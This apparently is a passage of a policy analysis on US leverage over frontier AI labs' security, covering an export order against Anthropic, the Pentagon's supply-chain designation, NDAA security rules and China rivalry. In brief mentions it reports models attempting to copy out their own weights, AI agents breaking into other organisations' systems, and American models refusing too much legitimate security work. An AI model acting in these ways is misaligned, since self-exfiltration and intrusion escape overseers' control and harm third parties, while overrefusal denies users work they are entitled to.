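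So a legally doubtful power can still be a strong threat if an order takes effect immediately and the government withdraws it before a judge can rule. It is less effective at imposing lasting costs. Anthropic could settle in June by adding a classifier and promising to cooperate. If officials had demanded hundreds of millions of dollars in security spending every year, a long court fight might have looked cheaper.

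### "Tools at our disposal"

Kessler's written statement for the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July did not mention Anthropic, but committee members asked about it. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told them the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter.

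Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That is hard to reconcile with reports that Commerce agencies had cleared Fable days before its launch, or with Anthropic's statement that the center thought highly of the original safeguards. The center may have changed its mind when it saw Amazon's findings, but the department has not published an assessment showing this.

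Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Executive Order 14409. Officials rarely state a regulatory threat so openly. The order, which Trump had signed six weeks earlier, made its review voluntary, but Kessler was describing what the government could do if companies stayed out.

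Kessler also called the Anthropic order a step towards objective standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Asked whether the administration would issue public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen." Two months later, the White House had not published even its voluntary framework.

Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, criticised the administration's approach as "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter of 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns, but worried that customers who could lose an American model overnight would plan around that risk and that some would turn to Chinese models. According to the letter, the share price of one Chinese AI lab on the US export blacklist roughly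 doubled after the June shutdown.

The senators asked the administration nine questions, including how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, how a company could present evidence or appeal, and what law allowed officials to demand changes to a model by raising the prospect of an export control. The last question describes government by threat. As an alternative, the senators urged the administration to work out a statutory framework with Congress.

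Anthropic had asked for much the same on 12 June, when it supported a government power to block unsafe releases as long as a law set out an open and fair procedure based on technical evidence. The company has an interest in rules that would have protected it, and Sacks has long accused it of using regulation to hold back competitors. But Republicans and Democrats in Congress, who did not share that commercial interest, asked similar questions about the missing criteria.

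The best defence of the order is that a dangerous model can do harm within days, while an official rulemaking takes months. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and paused access, "this would have never happened". These points could justify an emergency letter on 12 June, but they do little to justify leaving the company to guess for two weeks what would satisfy officials, or publishing no explanation once the emergency was over. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that Commerce could end the speculation about its motives by describing the threat and the steps a company must take to remove it.

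### What other companies could learn from it

The order showed that the government has enough power to stop a leading developer from selling its newest models, however a court might eventually have ruled. Part of that power, though, came from Anthropic's inability to tell American customers apart from foreigners, which was the only reason it lost the American ones. HSF Kramer notes that the company has since updated its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on users' citizenship. A company that can check nationality reliably would keep its domestic business, so a second order would hurt it less.

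The government was also more willing to intervene than its record suggested. On 21 May Trump refused to sign a voluntary testing order because he did not want to slow American companies. Three weeks later, his administration took about a day to decide on an export order that cut off allies who were using one of the most capable American models to defend their networks.

The order's lesson for other companies depends partly on why the government targeted Anthropic. The administration denied any connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two, and in August a judge ruled against the Pentagon's own measures, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported. Commerce left OpenAI's existing models alone even though they reportedly had comparable abilities. An official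 told Axios that no other model had yet passed the bar set by Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The request to OpenAI two weeks later supports the official's explanation and makes it less likely that the government was only retaliating against Anthropic.

It is much less clear that a company can avoid an order by behaving well. Complying with officials' requests did bring relief. The administration held back when Anthropic cut off the Korean company, and OpenAI was free to release GPT-5.6 widely within two weeks of limiting it. But before launching Fable, Anthropic had notified the government, worked with it on testing and spent thousands of hours with partners trying to break the safeguards, and it still received the order. Another company would conclude that it should stay on good terms with Washington and comply quickly with its requests,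 but it would not know what standard to meet because nobody had published one.

The larger problem for lab security is that the dispute was about what customers could do with a released model. Nobody accused Anthropic of letting a spy steal its weights. The concern about the Korean company came closest, since officials feared a rival state might benefit, but Anthropic had granted the access itself.

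Suppose another shutdown would cost a company $1 billion, and the company sees a 20% chance of one each year. Its expected loss is $200 million a year. If spending $50 million on better filters would halve that chance, the company would do it, because its expected loss would fall by $100 million. Spending $200 million on guarding the model weights would not change the chance of that kind of shutdown, so the order gives the company no reason to do it.

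The government could send a similar letter after a theft, but the thief would already have the weights. An export order would stop the company's foreign customers from using the model without stopping the thief. The threat of that harm could still make a company more careful beforehand, but only if it expected to be punished for a theft. Kessler's warning was about companies that skip a review of their models' abilities, not companies that fail to protect their models.

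## Can the Pentagon enforce security through its contracts?

Congress has told the Pentagon to deal with AI theft directly, whereas the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic was not about stolen weights. Section 1513 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and to make its contractors follow them. No other federal statute comes as close to a security mandate for AI labs. Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, after House leaders had kept preemption of state AI laws out of it.

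### What Section 1513 requires

Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the defence secretary must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The Pentagon must then add the framework to its procurement rules, or "take other similar action", so that it binds contractors. The rules would apply to any organisation that agrees to develop, deploy, store or host an AI system for the Pentagon.

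The section expressly covers model weights. It also covers source code, training data, the software developers use to test a system, and details of the methods and algorithms behind it, so the rules could protect a company's algorithmic insights as well as its weights.

Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do, with priority for the most capable systems. For these systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government systems that handle intelligence, command military forces or form part of weapons. California's SB 53, by comparison, lets a developer choose its own standard.

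The Pentagon also has a way to check whether companies comply. As far as possible, the framework must build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain sensitive government data. At its higher levels, outside assessors or government officials carry out the assessments. But CMMC exists to protect the government's information on contractors' networks, so the Pentagon would have to adapt it to protect a company's own inventions.

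The section protects only AI systems that the Pentagon acquires and their components. The Pentagon has not yet acquired a model that is still in training, though that may be the model a foreign spy wants most. A developer could also build a special version for the government, keep it in a guarded facility and leave its commercial models on ordinary servers. If the versions were closely related, a spy would target the commercial one. The Pentagon could argue that the methods and data behind both versions are components of the system it bought, but Congress also told it to tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology each contractor handles.

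Another clause requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security against the downsides of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favor speed. They cite a strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, three weeks after the act became law. In it, Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that does not fully behave as intended.

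### A law without a deadline

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the procurement rules. Its only deadline was for the Pentagon to update Congress's defence committees on its progress by 16 June 2026, 180 days after Trump signed the act. The section does not require the Pentagon to publish that update, so companies cannot count on it to learn when the rules will arrive.

CMMC is a discouraging precedent. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that it began with the defence act for fiscal 2020 and that the Pentagon finished it only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in about 2031. They could come sooner, because the Pentagon can now extend an existing assessment scheme. But according to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the procurement rulebook already has a backlog of changes, and the House wants a special team to deal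 with it.

The Pentagon is also under instructions to buy faster. Basumallik and colleagues write that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement to bring in the most advanced models quickly. The Pentagon can have both security and speed if it tells companies early what it expects. Otherwise, officials who must buy a model within weeks are unlikely to wait while the developer rebuilds its data centre.

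Section 6601 of the 2026 act separately directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The guidance could give companies some of the knowledge about attackers that they lack, but they would not have to follow it.

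### Reporting a theft

The fiscal 2027 defence bill could add a reporting scheme. A House subcommittee's draft from May, summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The summary refers to AI systems "within the Department of Defense", so the programme might not cover a theft from a developer's own servers. The draft would also create a framework for deploying new AI models rapidly. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

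Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a much stronger duty on 2 June 2026 in S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would add a clause to the Pentagon's new and existing contracts with frontier AI developers, giving them 72 hours to report a theft of model weights after discovering it. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempted theft, attempts by a model to copy its own weights out, and foreign attempts to obtain a company's secrets through its staff. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell Congress.

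This would close much of the gap that California's and New York's reporting rules leave on espionage. S. 4656 also goes further than Section 1513 in one respect, because it covers any model the contractor develops, trains or hosts, including unreleased models and models the Pentagon never uses.

The bill would not set a standard for preventing theft, however, and the 72-hour reporting deadline would start only when the company discovered a theft. A company that kept poor logs might never discover one, and so would have nothing to report. S. 4656 would also restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, so some senators who would support the reporting duty alone may not vote for it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was already about those two uses.

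### How Anthropic became a "supply chain risk"

By early 2026 the Pentagon knew a good deal about Anthropic's security. It had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had also received the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified government work. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

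That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

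Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

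Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even outside defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

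The Pentagon relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from 2010, lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives it a similar power but refers to what "any person" might do, not just an adversary, so it is easier to use against an American company. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a different court, and the courts disagreed.

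In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252, which did not authorise a boycott by contractors. The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government then argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic's future updates. Lin also found it contradictory that the government had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and then declared it a danger. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

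Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September. The judges held, two to one, that the 2018 law allowed Hegseth to exclude Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. The majority found that he "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

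Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse bases this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose if the court rehears the case.

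### What refusing would cost

The Pentagon can enforce a contract rule only against companies that want its business. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. If half of that were profit, a developer that turned down a contract of the same size would lose $50 million a year. In the earlier example, good security cost a company $200 million a year and prevented $50 million in theft losses, for a net cost of $150 million. That company would lose less by refusing the contract than by paying for the security.

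However, a company might also lose other customers. The table assumes the same profit margin throughout, and all its figures except the value of the Pentagon contract are invented.

| What the company loses if it refuses | Revenue lost per year | Profit lost per year | Does $150m of net security cost pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon contract | $100m | $50m | No |
| The contract and half of $600m in sales to defence contractors | $400m | $200m | Yes |
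| The contract and most customers with any military business | $3bn | $1.5bn | Yes |

With these figures, a company would comply only if refusing cost it more than $300 million in revenue, three times the most it could earn from the contract. The contract might be worth more than its price if, for example, it gave the company classified warnings about attackers or impressed other customers. Pentagon spending on AI may also grow.

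The cost to Anthropic depends on which measures survive in court. The company estimated that the full set would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence to dispute these estimates. But most of the damage would have come from the boycott, which Lin held to be unlawful. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

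Even the narrower designation can affect work it doesn't cover. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. A contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian work may find it easier to drop Claude than to keep the two apart. A company that failed to meet a Section 1513 rule would be better off, because it would lose Pentagon work without being given a label that deters other customers.

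A small contract could still pay for limited security. If a separate, well-guarded facility for the government's version of a model cost $40 million a year, the contract's $50 million profit would cover it. The company would build the facility and leave security for its other models unchanged. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's rules to have a wider effect and perhaps become an industry standard. That seems more likely if the Pentagon buys the same models as everyone else, because a company would then have to protect those models' weights wherever it stored them.

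The Pentagon also has to be willing to do without a company's models. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and by May eight companies had agreed to provide AI for classified networks. Yet he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and in April, during the dispute, the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's new Mythos model. A developer with a clear lead could reasonably expect the Pentagon to waive a security rule rather than give up the best model available. Officials would find it much easier to turn away a company that didn't meet the standard if a competitor with an equally good model did.

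### When the fight is about something else

The dispute showed companies that the Pentagon will exclude a leading American developer, which makes one part of a threat to enforce security more believable. Hegseth set a deadline and acted within hours of its passing, even though the Pentagon was using Claude and would have to replace it. If the September ruling stands, he also has broad legal power to do the same again.

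But Anthropic's security record did not protect it. The company had passed the Pentagon's vetting, and the department had not identified it as a supply chain risk before March. Even the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic wrote in April that the company's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Another developer would learn from this to accept the Pentagon's contract terms but would have no new reason to improve its security.

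The risk of a dispute over terms can make security a worse investment. Suppose a company must spend $300 million on a secure facility to win Pentagon work that earns it $100 million a year in profit for five years. It expects to earn $500 million, so it builds the facility. Now suppose that each year, including the first, there is a one-in-five chance that the government ends the relationship for good over something unrelated to security. The expected profit falls to about $269 million, which is less than the facility costs, so the company doesn't build it. The added threat of losing the work reduces security because the company cannot avoid that threat by being secure.

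Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank that supports the administration's policies, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot become part of military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. Buyers are entitled to insist on terms that suit them, so this argument supports ending the contract, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, better than it supports telling every military supplier to stop dealing with Anthropic. Anthropic warned in its petition to the appeals court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

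The supply chain label has also become harder to interpret. Congress created the power in section 3252 to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and a developer whose defences were so weak that foreign spies could tamper with its models would be a natural target. If the Pentagon had first used the label against such a developer, other companies would have checked their own defences. After the dispute with Anthropic, they might assume that the next company to receive it had quarrelled with Hegseth.

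A clear Pentagon rule under Section 1513 would avoid much of this confusion, because companies would know in advance what to do and could prove through certification that they had done it. The Pentagon could also pay for some of the security directly, as it already reimburses contractors' costs on many weapons programmes. If it covered $200 million of the $300 million facility in the example, the company would build it despite the risk of losing the contract.

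## Does rivalry with China favour security rules or oppose them?

In May 2026 President Trump refused to sign an order on voluntary testing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Three weeks earlier, Senators Banks and Grassley had written to nine AI companies because they feared that Chinese spies would steal that lead. Trump and the senators agree that the United States must stay ahead, but that goal can be used to argue for or against regulation.

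### Two arguments from one premise

Security hawks are officials and legislators who want stronger government action to protect American AI from China. Their concerns suggest an argument for regulation that requires AI companies to guard their models better. The argument is that much of America's lead in AI is in model weights, so a country that steals the weights gains that lead as well, and companies cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service on their own.

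Deregulators reply that America's lead over China comes from speed, and that rules put it at risk by slowing companies down. David Sacks made this case on television in June, warning against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". Trump took the same position in September, after the break-in at Hugging Face, when he refused to "stifle Growth". *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he also said the Justice Department would restrain companies if necessary, but did not say under which law.

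Some officials accept parts of both arguments. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports Sean Cairncross saying on 1 October that AI companies had to secure themselves against China if America was to keep its lead. But he warned that a government that gets directly involved tends to "adjust the dials directly", which would slow innovation and be hard to reverse.

### What Banks wanted to know

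Senator Jim Banks pressed the hawks' case in three letters between April and August 2026. In the first, which his office published, he and Grassley asked each company nine questions. The questions included whether the company could keep Chinese attackers out, what it would need if it could not, how many people with access to its weights were Chinese nationals, and which jobs it considered too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold.

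Two questions were about notifying the government, one of thefts and the other of models that tried to send out their own weights. A company without a notification policy had to say so and explain why.

The senators asked for answers by late May, but none of the nine companies appears to have published one by early December. Some may have answered privately, but that would not help outsiders judge whether companies can keep China out. A company that said it could not would have supported the hawks' argument, and a claim that it could would have been hard to check. The senators did not mention a bill or a subpoena, and they ended by asking what help the companies would like from the government.

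Banks went further in a letter of 13 May to five senior officials (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). He rejected both a laissez-faire policy and "extremely heavy-handed approaches" that would give up the lead. He asked which incidents companies should be "expected or mandated" to report immediately, and his first example was the theft of a model's weights by China. He also asked what policies would fill the gap if a company decided, for financial or political reasons, not to share information under a voluntary agreement.

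His third letter went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Banks argued that oversight has to cover models companies use internally but have not released (Office of Senator Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). He asked how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful ones, and how a "FINRA for AI" would deal with them. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, so an AI equivalent would be industry self-regulation supervised by the government.

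The letters showed AI companies that an influential Republican was worried about theft of model weights, but did not specify what level of security would satisfy him or what would happen to companies that fell short.

### How much would a thief gain?

Some hawks give a reason to doubt that China could erase the whole US lead by stealing model weights. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power is likely to be the decisive factor in the competition. Feith (2026), *AI and the American Dream*, cites estimates that Nvidia's leading AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei will also probably produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. If China is short of chips, it could run a stolen model for fewer users and would have less capacity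 to train a better one. It could still use the model for hacking or intelligence work, which needs far fewer chips.

A stolen model also loses its value as the thief's own models improve. If Sacks is right about the size of the lead, China would have an equally good model of its own within nine months. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote that even a six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. Their example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which an American developer judged in September to be about as good at building software exploits as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. That suggests the United States still leads in cybersecurity, by slightly less than six months.

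A theft would do more lasting damage if China could use the stolen model to build better ones. In his May letter, Banks wrote that developing AI systems that outperform humans at AI research was perhaps the most important threshold to reach before China does, because such systems could lead to "rapid and self-reinforcing improvements".

It is easier to accept that companies cannot stop a state on their own, because they lack the government's intelligence about attackers. But that alone does not justify a mandate. If Chinese intelligence could get in however much a company spent, ordering it to spend more would waste money, and the company would need government help instead. A mandate makes most sense when a company could reduce the risk itself but doesn't, because others would bear most of the loss.

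### Would a security rule slow companies down?

Sacks warned about an agency that would have to approve models before release. Such a review would delay each model, but companies could guard their weights without that delay. A security rule would slow them in other ways, because researchers would have to wait for access and move some work to isolated machines. It would probably slow companies most if it barred Chinese nationals from sensitive jobs, since they could lose some of their best researchers.

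Restrictions on AI models can also drive customers to Chinese ones. In an August letter published by Senator Schiff's office, the five Democratic senators who criticised the Anthropic order gave the example of a company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused too much of the work. This is a good argument against badly designed limits on what models may do, but it has little bearing on a rule about who can copy the weights, which would not change the answers customers get.

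Cairncross has argued that security need not slow companies down. Cybersecurity Dive quotes him as saying that technical security should be "a fundamental piece" of the ability to scale innovation quickly. He opposes detailed regulation, and in August he warned that overly prescriptive rules could be obsolete within 48 hours (CIO Dive, 2026). That is an exaggeration, because a duty to vet staff or log every access to the weights would still be useful after two days. But the Pentagon took about six years to finish its certification scheme for contractors, so he has reason to worry about detailed rules arriving late. A law that sets a level of protection and leaves the methods open, as Section 1513 largely does, would go out of date more slowly.

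Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, argued in August that conversations between officials and AI executives would prevent more security crises than regulation would. Cybersecurity Dive reports that he pointed to how much more carefully OpenAI and Anthropic were behaving after the break-ins. But those incidents had publicly embarrassed both companies. A spy who steals a model will try to hide the theft, so a careless company may never face the same pressure to improve. Alm also said the government had many ways to stop a lab from going too far, but he would not describe them.

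Bessent prefers lawsuits, and told Congress that AI companies should be liable for what they build and should not get the exemption he said they wanted. Liability could work well when a company's own agents damage somebody's computers. But if a model's weights are stolen, the victims of a later cyberattack would have to show that the attackers used that model, and probably also that the developer's carelessness allowed the theft. The chance of such a lawsuit gives a company little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on security.

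### When both arguments can be right

Whether a security rule protects the lead depends on how much it slows research and how much it lowers the risk of theft. Suppose it slows research by a fraction *d*, which costs *12d* months of progress a year. It lowers the yearly chance of a theft by *r*, and a theft would cost the country *T* months of its lead. The rule then protects more of the lead than it costs when

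*rT > 12d*

The table assumes that a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, the lower end of Sacks's estimate. The slowdowns are invented.

| Slowdown in research | Progress lost per year | Reduction in the yearly chance of theft needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 4 percentage points |
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 percentage points |
| 20% | 2.4 months | 40 percentage points |

If the chance of a theft is only 5% a year, security measures can lower it by at most five points, so a rule that slows research by more than 2.5% does more harm than good. If the chance is 40% and better security would halve it, even a rule that slows research by 10% would at least break even. Rules can therefore slow research, as deregulators argue, and still be necessary for the country, as hawks argue, if theft is likely enough or the slowdown is small enough.

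One simplification in the formula favours security rules, and another favours their opponents. The formula treats the theft as a lasting loss, which is too pessimistic if China soon catches up by itself and the stolen model does not help it build the next one. It also treats a month lost in America as a month gained by China. That overstates the harm from a slowdown if Chinese developers make some of their progress by copying American models, because a slowdown would leave them less to copy.

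Neither Sacks nor Banks quantified the slowdown or the risk of theft. Banks in effect requested an estimate of the risk when he asked Bessent how hard it would be to steal the best unreleased models. The government could estimate the slowdown by asking companies how much time their researchers already lose to security checks.

### Where the hawks put their effort

China hawks have done much more to keep chips from China than to make American labs secure their models. In FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter dated 17 June, 22 policy specialists and advocates asked congressional leaders to add five measures to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The group included staff of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal AI rules.

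| Measure | Who would mainly have to act | Effect on a thief who already has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Limit sales of advanced AI chips, with review by Congress (AI Overwatch Act) | American chipmakers and the Commerce Department | Fewer chips to run the model on |
| Stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips remotely (Remote Access Security Act) | Cloud and AI infrastructure providers, which would have to check their customers | Fewer chips to rent |
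| Verify where chips are and report possible smuggling (Chip Security Act) | Chipmakers | Fewer smuggled chips |
| Align allied limits on chipmaking machines (MATCH Act) | Equipment makers and allied governments | Fewer Chinese-made chips in later years |
| Punish large-scale distillation (Deterring American AI Model Theft Act) | The US government, against foreign companies that copy models | None |

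The second measure would apply to Google, Microsoft and Amazon because they rent out chips as well as developing AI, but it would only require them to check their customers. None of the five measures requires a developer to protect its own models' weights. The phrase "AI model theft" in the letter refers to distillation.

Feith backed the same five bills in June, and a sixth that would keep Chinese chipmaking equipment out of American factories that receive federal money. He included "model security" in his list of what Congress should protect, but none of the six bills would set a standard for it. He also argued that export controls are consistent with "light-touch regulation at home", because refusing to sell strategic technology to an adversary does not limit what companies do in America. So a hawk can accept the deregulators' view of domestic rules and still want much tougher rules on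 exports. This may explain why people with different views on AI regulation could sign the June letter.

There are practical reasons to start with chips. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips to China through 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. By contrast, nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Chip controls also make stolen weights less useful.

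Distillation has attracted attention too. In April the White House promised to promote information-sharing and help companies detect it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Feith complained in June that the administration had done little more than "name and shame". In July Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for tighter export controls and wider limits on contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*.

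Even Banks, who had asked detailed questions about model weights, championed a chip bill. By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to add his AI Overwatch Act and two other export control bills to the defence package, and the last senator whose approval they needed had given it. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that the measures would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

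### Guarding some weights and publishing others

Some hawks also want American companies to release their model weights openly. On 14 August Banks urged the administration to create incentives for American open-weight models and to "limit dependence" on Chinese ones, according to Reuters' *Republican Senator Urges Trump to Back Open-Weight AI Models Amid Industry Debate* (2026). He worried that Beijing could exploit that dependence, as it has with rare earths. The House committees' November report includes a group of recommendations headed "Build the American Alternative" and compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which became so widespread in the United States that Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it.

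Rules for American labs do not solve this problem. The White House left open models out of its voluntary testing framework, and a consultant quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models. An American model that companies can download and adapt as easily as the Chinese ones might win back some users.

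Banks wrote this letter nine days after asking Bessent how well companies were guarding their unreleased models. The two positions are consistent if the published models are weaker than the guarded ones. Suppose the best closed American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one. Publishing an American model that only matches the Chinese one would give China little it does not already have, but a model three months ahead would give away half the lead without any theft. The AI Diffusion Rule made a similar distinction by controlling only closed models stronger than the best open ones.

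Competition makes that line hard to maintain. To attract users, an American open model has to be as good as the free Chinese models, which keep improving. A strict security rule could also lead a company to publish a model that is no longer the best, if guarding its weights costs $200 million a year and publishing them costs almost nothing. Legislators could prevent this by forbidding companies to publish their most capable models, but that would provoke a bigger dispute. In July Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other technology companies and investors urged policymakers not to restrict open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called open-weight models a possible security risk.

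### Strong feelings about China, but few rules for labs

Fear of China has not always led to action, even on chips. Feith noted that the administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. It also shelved a rule that would have covered subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Beijing would have less reason to retaliate against a rule that made American companies guard their own servers, so the main opposition would probably come from the companies and officials who agree with Sacks.

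Those officials have had the advantage inside the administration. The think tank CSIS notes in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of its new cybersecurity clearinghouse. The agencies with much of the government's technical expertise, including the Defense Department and Cairncross's office, got only consulting roles.

The November chip rule suggests that it takes a scandal to turn hawkish concern into regulation. Hawks had complained for years that Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, and the House had passed a bill on the problem in January. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the November rule the first policy response to a later scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. A confirmed theft of model weights could create similar pressure, but officials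 would have fewer ready-made proposals. The nearest are the old export conditions for weights stored abroad and the standards that Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write.

A company therefore has little reason to see general hawkishness toward China as a threat that its security will be regulated. In the earlier example, spending $200 million on security was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a mandate by at least 25 percentage points. A new chip law may be very likely, but Congress will pass or reject it whatever the company does to protect its weights.

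A duty to report weight thefts might be the easiest rule for both camps to accept. It would slow research very little, and it would give the government evidence about how often thefts happen, one of the main things the two sides disagree about. Banks has asked whether companies should have such a duty, and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, has proposed one for companies with Pentagon contracts.

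## Could Congress make the threat good?

A federal law could cover every frontier developer, including one that turns down Pentagon contracts, and a new president could not quickly revoke it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for such a law in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require advanced models to be tested and let the government block dangerous ones.

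### Three proposals

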